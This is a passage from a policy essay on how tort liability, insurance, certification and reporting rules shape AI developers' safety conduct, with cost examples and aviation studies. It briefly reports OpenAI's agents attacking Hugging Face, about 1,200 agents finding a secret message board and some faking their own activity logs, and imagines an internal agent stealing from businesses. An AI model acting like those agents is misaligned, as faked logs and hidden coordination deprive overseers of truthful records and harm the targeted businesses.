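Negligence law covers internal use because the duty of care does not depend on a sale. The harder problem is identifying the developer, which Hugging Face could not do until OpenAI came forward. If an internal agent quietly stole from thousands of small businesses, many might never learn whose agent it was. The summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires are confidential, so they would not help the victims.

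### Harms larger than the company

Suppose a $3 billion precaution would halve a 1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster. It would cut expected harm from $20 billion to $10 billion, so it is clearly worth buying. But a developer with only $500 billion to lose would bear just part of the harm from a disaster. Under strict liability, the precaution would cut the developer's own expected loss from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. That saves the developer less than the precaution costs, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

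In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so under strict liability it chooses the more profitable release.

Negligence can give the developer a stronger reason to take the $3 billion precaution. If a jury would clear the developer for taking it, the precaution removes the entire $5 billion expected loss. Even with only a 20% chance of being cleared, the developer would break even. It would face a 0.5% chance of disaster and, if one happened, an 80% chance of losing in court, so its expected loss would fall from $5 billion to $2 billion, which offsets the precaution's cost.

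That advantage disappears if courts make a careless developer pay only for disasters the precaution would have prevented, because the precaution then saves it only $2.5 billion. Ramakrishnan's insolvency argument therefore works best if courts are as lenient about causation as Ramakrishnan expects.

Weil's punitive damages could also solve the problem. If the developer expected to pay *N* in damages for near misses, the precaution would save it $10 billion by cutting *N* from $20 billion to $10 billion. But if a near miss has only a 4% chance of happening, the award would have to be $500 billion, everything the developer has, for its expected payment to be $20 billion. If a near miss is any less likely, the developer cannot pay the full award.

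Liability might make a developer more reckless after a disaster. If it expects the court's ruling to bankrupt it, it has little left to lose and may race to build a more powerful model that could earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and thinks a negligence rule would reduce the temptation without removing it.

### Whether fear of lawsuits discourages safety research

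Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection to relying on tort law is that it can discourage companies from studying the dangers of their own products. Records of that research may help prove that a company was careless, that its product caused an injury, and that it knew of the risk. Proof that it knew could lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals face the same problem, but regulators can require them to test. The problem is worse in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

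Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance of causing an injury that costs the company $200 million in damages, and that the award triples if the company knew about the flaw. A company that never looks for the flaw expects to pay $10 million. If it finds the flaw and does nothing, it expects to pay $30 million. If fixing the flaw costs $5 million, the company is better off looking. If the fix costs $20 million, the company would still pay for it once it knew, but would have saved $10 million by never looking. Liability therefore discourages research mainly into problems that are expensive to fix, which may include some of the most dangerous ones.

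Testing can also help a developer defend itself. Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI's answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, in which the company said it had thoroughly tested GPT-4o, including on users' mental health, and cited its published safety results. A company without such records would have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful.

Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial solution to the problem at best. Plaintiffs would no longer need evidence of carelessness, but juries would still award more against a company that knew of a danger. Evidence that its model caused the harm would also become even more costly to the company, because the plaintiff would have to prove little else.

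Under Weil's formula, juries would estimate *N* from what the developer knew or reasonably should have known, so a developer could not reduce the award by choosing not to investigate. But juries would also rely on evaluations of the model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer's most alarming results could become the plaintiffs' best evidence. Plaintiffs would struggle to show what a test would have found if the developer had never run it.

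The size of this effect is unknown because nobody outside the companies can count the tests that developers decided not to run. Developers still publish a lot about dangerous capabilities despite facing dozens of lawsuits, which suggests that liability has not stopped the research, but outsiders cannot tell from the publications what developers left out.

Legislatures could counter the incentive. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or letting courts treat that work as evidence of care. Another option, from Ramakrishnan, is to award extra damages against a developer that loses a case after failing to look for the danger or to hire independent investigators. In the example above, tripling the award against a company that never looked would raise its expected cost to $30 million, so it would do better to look for the flaw and spend $20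 million fixing it.

Ramakrishnan also suggests making directors personally liable after some catastrophes if the company had not hired independent investigators, but doubts that any of these changes would be enough. The penalties apply only after someone sues successfully, whereas a regulator can demand tests before a developer releases a model.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not deploy the model. Developers would therefore have to pay for the risk at deployment, before any lawsuit. Weil admits that this is partly advance regulation.

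The main difficulty is the amount of insurance needed. In the example of the $2 trillion disaster, the developer would buy the $3 billion precaution only if it and its insurer together had more than $600 billion at stake, assuming the premium fell in proportion to the risk. The developer has $500 billion, so it would need more than $100 billion of insurance, over 300 times the largest figure reported for OpenAI's cover in 2025. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers usually cap their coverage and may be unable to price these risks.

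The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with a similar problem by requiring nuclear power companies to buy insurance and capping their liability beyond that coverage. Weil opposes this approach for AI because the public would bear the cost of the worst disasters. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so Weil wants developers to keep worrying about the largest risks.

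Even an insurer with enough money may not make its customers safer. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) argues that insurance can reduce harm when a company would otherwise be judgment-proof, underestimate its risks or cut corners to keep up with competitors. All three could apply to frontier AI. But an ordinary insurance market might not reduce harm in this way, so Trout suggests making insurance mandatory, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and encouraging a specialised insurer or a mutual, which its customers own. Developers in a mutual would have a reason to check on each other, since they would all help pay for any member's disaster. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement just by insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

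In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) would impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, only under certain conditions. These depend partly on who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure it. Developers are probably in the best position to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but it is much less certain that anyone can insure it. By this test, the case for strict liability is therefore weakest for the disasters that worry Weil most.

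### Private standards in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes that governments authorise private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but developers would have a reason to seek it because it would protect them from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies could hire experts and update their standards faster than a legislature could.

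Developers would have a strong reason to join, and could share test results with the certifier with less worry that the results would help someone sue them over misuse. But they would prefer the most lenient certifier, so the scheme depends on the government removing certifiers that approve unsafe companies. To do that, an agency would need much of the expertise that Ball hopes the private certifiers will supply.

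Van der Merwe and colleagues share Sarel's concern that companies with this kind of protection will do only the minimum. Suppose a certified developer discovers a $10 million safeguard that would prevent $50 million of expected harm from misuse. If nobody can sue over that misuse, the safeguard wouldn't reduce the damages the developer pays, so the developer may not adopt it until the certifier requires it. This is a serious drawback while safety methods are still changing quickly.

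### Required safety records

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose that developers document their safety work more thoroughly, drawing on rules for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. They argue that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it hard to check developers' claims or decide who is liable for harm. If every developer had to run certain tests and keep the results, none could protect itself from liability by not looking for dangers.

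A general duty to keep records would not be enough, because a company could still choose easy tests or describe the results vaguely. Someone independent would have to set the minimum tests and check the work. Lawmakers would also have to decide who could use the records. Staff may write as little as the rule allows if plaintiffs can obtain everything, but victims may be unable to prove their cases if the records stay secret.

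In aviation, US law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can use much of the factual material that investigators collect. A similar compromise for AI could let investigators give frank opinions about an accident while leaving the underlying test results and logs available to the people it hurt.

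## Speed, information costs and reach compared

Developers came under seven kinds of pressure, in cases ranging from the pirated books to the Hugging Face attack. Days in the table run from the complaint, order or letter that started each one, or from the governor's signature for SB 53. European privacy and the rules on frontier models have two rows each because two authorities acted very differently in each area.

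| Case | Pressure | First change | Days to that change | Days to a binding obligation | What became public | Other developers bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated books | Private class action | Anthropic settles and agrees to delete its pirated files | 371 | 700 | Size and sources of the library | No |
| Song lyrics | Private suit | Anthropic strengthens its filters | Unknown | 442 | Internal memos and examples of leaked lyrics | No |
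| Opt-outs | Private suits, then an EU statute | OpenAI explains how to block its crawler | Under 42 | About 765 | Brief summaries of training data | Yes, in the EU |
| Privacy: ChatGPT in Italy | Regulator's emergency order | OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in Italy | 1 | 0 | Legal grounds, conditions and OpenAI's responses | No |
| Privacy: Meta's training | Complaints and talks with a regulator | Meta pauses its plan | 8 | None | Summary of the changes | No |
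| Teenagers using ChatGPT | Private suit | OpenAI launches parental controls | 34 | None | Allegations and OpenAI's replies | No |
| Frontier rules: SB 53 | State statute | Anthropic publishes a framework to comply | About 80 | 94 | Frameworks and model reports | Yes |
| Frontier rules: Claude Fable 5 | Export-control order | Anthropic withdraws two models | 0 | 0 | Anthropic's account, but not the government's evidence | No |
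| Hugging Face attack | Letter from 15 states, then a state suit | OpenAI announces tighter controls on testing | 15 | None | Technical reports and California's complaint | No |

Some of these counts make officials look faster than they were. SB 53 took effect 94 days after Newsom signed it, but about 15 months after he vetoed its stricter predecessor. Ireland's regulator had known about Meta's plan for around three months before Meta paused it, and OpenAI had already paused some of its research when the 15 states wrote to it. These are also prominent cases, and a suit that changes nothing gets little attention, so a wider sample would probably make every kind of pressure look slower.

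### Quick changes and slow obligations

Developers facing private suits often made changes long before a court required any. OpenAI had parental controls running 34 days after the Raines sued, and Character Technologies announced a suicide-hotline pop-up within a day of Garcia's complaint. Binding obligations took 442 days in the lyrics case and 700 in the books case, and the Raines' suit has produced none after more than 15 months.

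The books case is an exception, because Anthropic kept its pirated files for more than a year after the authors sued. Cost probably explains the difference. A developer can add a pop-up or publish instructions for blocking a crawler at little expense, and can easily withdraw them later. The books settlement required Anthropic to give up millions of books and pay $1.5 billion, which is hard to reverse, and Anthropic agreed to it only after the judge had certified a class whose claims could have bankrupted the company.

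But developers also made some very expensive changes immediately. Anthropic withdrew its two newest models on the day it received the Commerce Department's order, and OpenAI cut off Italy within a day. Each company faced an authority that could already issue orders with immediate effect. Creating such an authority takes much longer. The EU's AI Act took more than four years to go from proposal to its first duties for general-purpose models.

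Courts can also move quickly when the request is urgent and the question is narrow. A California judge took about a week to order OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked, and the Cologne court ruled on Meta's AI training in less than two weeks. But a court took about 16 months to rule on the music publishers' urgent request to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics, and then denied it.

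### Threats and final decisions

None of the first changes in the table followed a trial verdict. In five of the nine rows, the developer acted while it faced only a threat. Anthropic also published its SB 53 framework before the law took effect, but Newsom had already signed the law and the company knew what it would have to do. Two changes followed emergency orders, and one was part of a settlement.

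Changes made under threat are the hardest to attribute, because customers, journalists and several officials may be pressing for them at once. They are also the easiest to reverse. OpenAI could remove its parental controls without breaking a court order, but Anthropic would have to answer to a judge if it weakened its lyric filters.

A regulator's final decision can still be overturned. Italy's regulator took 20 months to decide to fine OpenAI, and a court later annulled the decision. Binding duties can also be weaker than voluntary ones. For example, California's law on companion chatbots is weaker than the limits Character Technologies itself set for minors.

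### Three ways to get the facts

Discovery revealed the most about what a developer had done and why, at least in the books case. It is expensive, but plaintiffs can share the cost. If it cost $10 million to find out what OpenAI knew about the dangers of ChatGPT, plaintiffs in the 33 coordinated California cases could split the bill at about $300,000 per case. Most families still couldn't afford that unless a law firm paid.

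Much of what a company hands over in a lawsuit stays secret. US judges usually let it mark documents as confidential, so the other side's lawyers can read them but not publish them. Courts are less willing to seal evidence supporting a motion that could decide the case. This helps explain why so much about Anthropic's library became public when the company asked for early summary judgment.

When a regulator subpoenas a company, taxpayers rather than a private plaintiff pay for the request, though the company still pays its own lawyers to respond. The subpoena may not produce many records, as California complained after subpoenaing OpenAI. Other states may know even less when they sue. In its complaint against OpenAI and Altman, the Florida Attorney General's office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes its other allegations "upon information and belief",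 a standard phrase for what a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

Reporting duties shift most of the cost of producing information to the developer, and they cover companies that nobody has sued. Outsiders can cheaply check the part that is made public. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation made in September 2026 by the Midas Project, a watchdog that had complained about an earlier OpenAI model. The group alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. The Midas Project could check for the documents without a subpoena, but only the state attorney general can seek a penalty.

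Incident reports are much less open, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). State officials can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but someone harmed in the incident cannot get it with a records request. A plaintiff could ask for the developer's own records in discovery, but would first have to know there was something to sue over.

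A reporting duty also does not cover anything outside its definitions. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 agents had found the secret message board, and some had faked parts of their own activity logs.

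### One company or all of them

Only the two statutes in the table bound developers that had not been individually targeted. Each settlement or order covered one company, though rivals sometimes changed their behavior too. OpenAI, for example, limited the release of GPT-5.6 after the order against Anthropic.

A rule removes the advantage that a careless company has over a careful one. This was an explicit aim of SB 53. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said it would turn developers' existing safety commitments into law to "establish a level playing field". But a rule has to get through a legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions along the way and that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it.

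A settlement needs only the agreement of the parties and, in some cases, a judge's approval, so it can require much more of one company than a rule can, as the states' deal with Meta did. The states also tried to give that deal some of a rule's effect on other companies by tying part of the payment to what Meta's competitors accept.

Rules can spread beyond the state or country where they were made. California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. But companies can sue to block a rule, and xAI has done so with California's law on training-data summaries, so far without success.

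### How one kind of pressure leads to another

Private suits helped get officials and legislators involved. After the Raines sued, Bonta discussed their suit directly with Altman, according to Bloomberg Law. Garcia publicly supported SB 243, the companion-chatbot bill that California passed a year after she sued. That law in turn gives injured users a new right to sue.

Ziosi describes SB 53 as a law meant to generate evidence for later policy by having companies disclose how they manage risks and having the government check their claims. A reporting duty could also supply evidence for a lawsuit, but it does not seem to have done so in California's case against OpenAI, which relies heavily on what the company published voluntarily.

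The attack may still lead to a stronger reporting law. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the request may not have put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

These links make it risky to rank the different kinds of pressure by their direct results. For example, both Garcia and the legislature played a part in SB 243, and both the Raines and the attorneys general influenced OpenAI's later safeguards.

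### What happened when aircraft makers could no longer be sued

AI cases are too few and too recent to show whether liability reduces accidents, but small aircraft have a much longer record. The US General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most product liability claims against the makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was more than 18 years old. The average plane was over 24 years old, so the bar immediately applied to most of the fleet.

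*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the law to study owners and pilots. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in safety at that age should come from the people using it. Owners and pilots who can no longer claim compensation from the manufacturer have more reason to avoid a crash. Moral hazard is the opposite effect, in which people take less care because someone else will pay.

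Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, including extra planes that had crashed and weighting the results to correct for this. They compared planes younger and older than 18 years before and after the law, allowing for age, model, year and type of use. The annual chance of an accident fell by 0.084 percentage points from a base of about 0.74%, a drop of 11.2%.

They then looked only at the years after 1994, when planes turned 18 at different times. Accidents fell by 11.6%, almost the same amount. When they pretended that the law had passed in 1987, they found no such fall, which suggests that turning 18 did not by itself make planes safer. A simpler comparison of 17- and 19-year-old planes suggested a drop of about 15%, but that result was not statistically significant. The 2012 journal version put the main estimate at about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's post *Aviation,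 Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful. They retired more planes and flew much less at night. In accidents caused by weather, which a pilot's precautions should have done little to prevent, the crews of exempted planes were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed a flight plan, and the planes were more likely to have been inspected recently. The fall in accidents seems to have come mainly from minor ones, and serious ones showed no significant change. Helland and Tabarrok do not put great weight on that breakdown, because it implies that minor accidents almost disappeared.

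Another aviation study, *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008), found that liability can make people less safe by raising prices. According to the study, manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% over the next two decades.

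Neither result applies directly to AI. Helland and Tabarrok deliberately held the manufacturer's choices constant, so their study cannot show whether fear of lawsuits makes a manufacturer design a safer product. That is the main question about AI developers, who can alter a model months or even days after releasing it. The closest match to an old plane is a model that people have already downloaded, because its developer can no longer fix it. However, a pilot who takes a risk is usually on board, while someone who misuses a downloaded model may be trying to hurt other people and would not become more careful if the developer's liability ended.

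The study is probably more informative about business customers. A retailer has less reason to check an AI-generated jingle for copied lyrics if the developer will pay its legal costs. Developers have partly dealt with this by refusing to pay if the customer switches off the filters.

Nelson and Drews' finding would matter if liability made new models so expensive that customers stayed with older, less safe ones. Developers can prevent some of that by retiring old models from their own services, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but they cannot stop people from moving to a free model with weaker safeguards. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute makes the related argument that courts may be biased against new kinds of risk, and so discourage new products that would be safer overall.

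### Whether product liability is worth its cost

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that for many widely sold goods, suits by injured customers probably cost more than they are worth. Shavell used his four factors to compare liability with regulation, but in this paper he and Polinsky ask what liability adds when a company already faces both regulators and customers who will stop buying a dangerous product.

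"The Uneasy Case for Product Liability" found little evidence that product liability adds much safety. Aircraft makers' liability costs rose roughly ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s, but the fatal accident rate did not fall faster. A study of US road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no detectable effect from suits against carmakers. Suits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of 2 a year to 217, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

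The legal system is also an expensive way to compensate victims, who may already have insurance. In one national survey that Polinsky and Shavell cite, victims received 46 cents of every dollar that defendants paid.

The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that this evidence is far too weak to justify abolishing a whole body of law. There were only a few studies, with rough data, and two earlier reviews of the same work had reached no firm conclusion. Failing to detect an effect in such data does not show that there was none. The study of road deaths also included case histories of particular defects, and its author judged that liability had contributed to the improvement in most of them.

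Goldberg and Zipursky add that planes and vaccines are unusual products. The technology that keeps a plane in the air also keeps it from crashing, so manufacturers would work on it anyway. Biology and regulation leave vaccine makers few alternative designs. They point instead to a 1983 study based on interviews with executives at large companies. It found that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, although the executives often could not tell what the courts wanted them to change.

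Goldberg and Zipursky's most useful argument for understanding AI is that lawsuits, news coverage and regulation reinforce each other. A suit may uncover a danger that journalists then report and a regulator investigates. Without the suits, the other two may become weaker. Polinsky and Shavell accept that publicity from litigation can do this, but they give it much less weight. The chatbot cases fit Goldberg and Zipursky's description well, since the families' suits came before much of the official activity.

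Goldberg and Zipursky also object on principle. If a toaster catches fire because its maker carelessly ignored the risk, they think the person it burns should be able to hold the company accountable, whether or not doing so makes future toasters safer. They admit the system is costly and sometimes unpredictable, but see those as problems to fix.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for AI than for cars, because it depends on strong market forces and strong regulation. Customers may not recognise a dangerous chatbot, and some may prefer one that flatters them. Regulators have far less experience with AI than with cars, and SB 53 lets each developer decide which precautions are enough. The argument is stronger for large companies that buy AI services, since they have lawyers who can compare contracts and can switch to another supplier.

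The cost estimate does not fit every AI case either. In *Bartz* the authors' lawyers received only 6.8% of the settlement fund, although that excludes Anthropic's defence costs. Class actions can spread legal work over hundreds of thousands of claims. The families suing OpenAI have to prove what caused each death, so their costs may be closer to Polinsky and Shavell's average.

Polinsky and Shavell, though sceptical of liability, see a stronger case for it when a company injures strangers. A pizza shop loses customers if its food makes them ill, but probably not if its delivery driver hits a pedestrian. Hugging Face was likewise a stranger when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and most victims of a biological weapon that a model helped design would be too. Their reasoning therefore gives some support to liability for the harms that worry safety researchers most.

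Helland and Tabarrok's study of small aircraft cannot show how well liability would prevent harms from AI. They could measure an 11% change because small aircraft crash often, a federal agency keeps a register of them, and the planes stay in use for decades. Nobody keeps a comparable register of AI models and the accidents they cause, and developers would replace the models several times before researchers had collected enough ordinary accidents to compare two legal rules. No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so researchers have no rate of catastrophes to compare before and after a new law.
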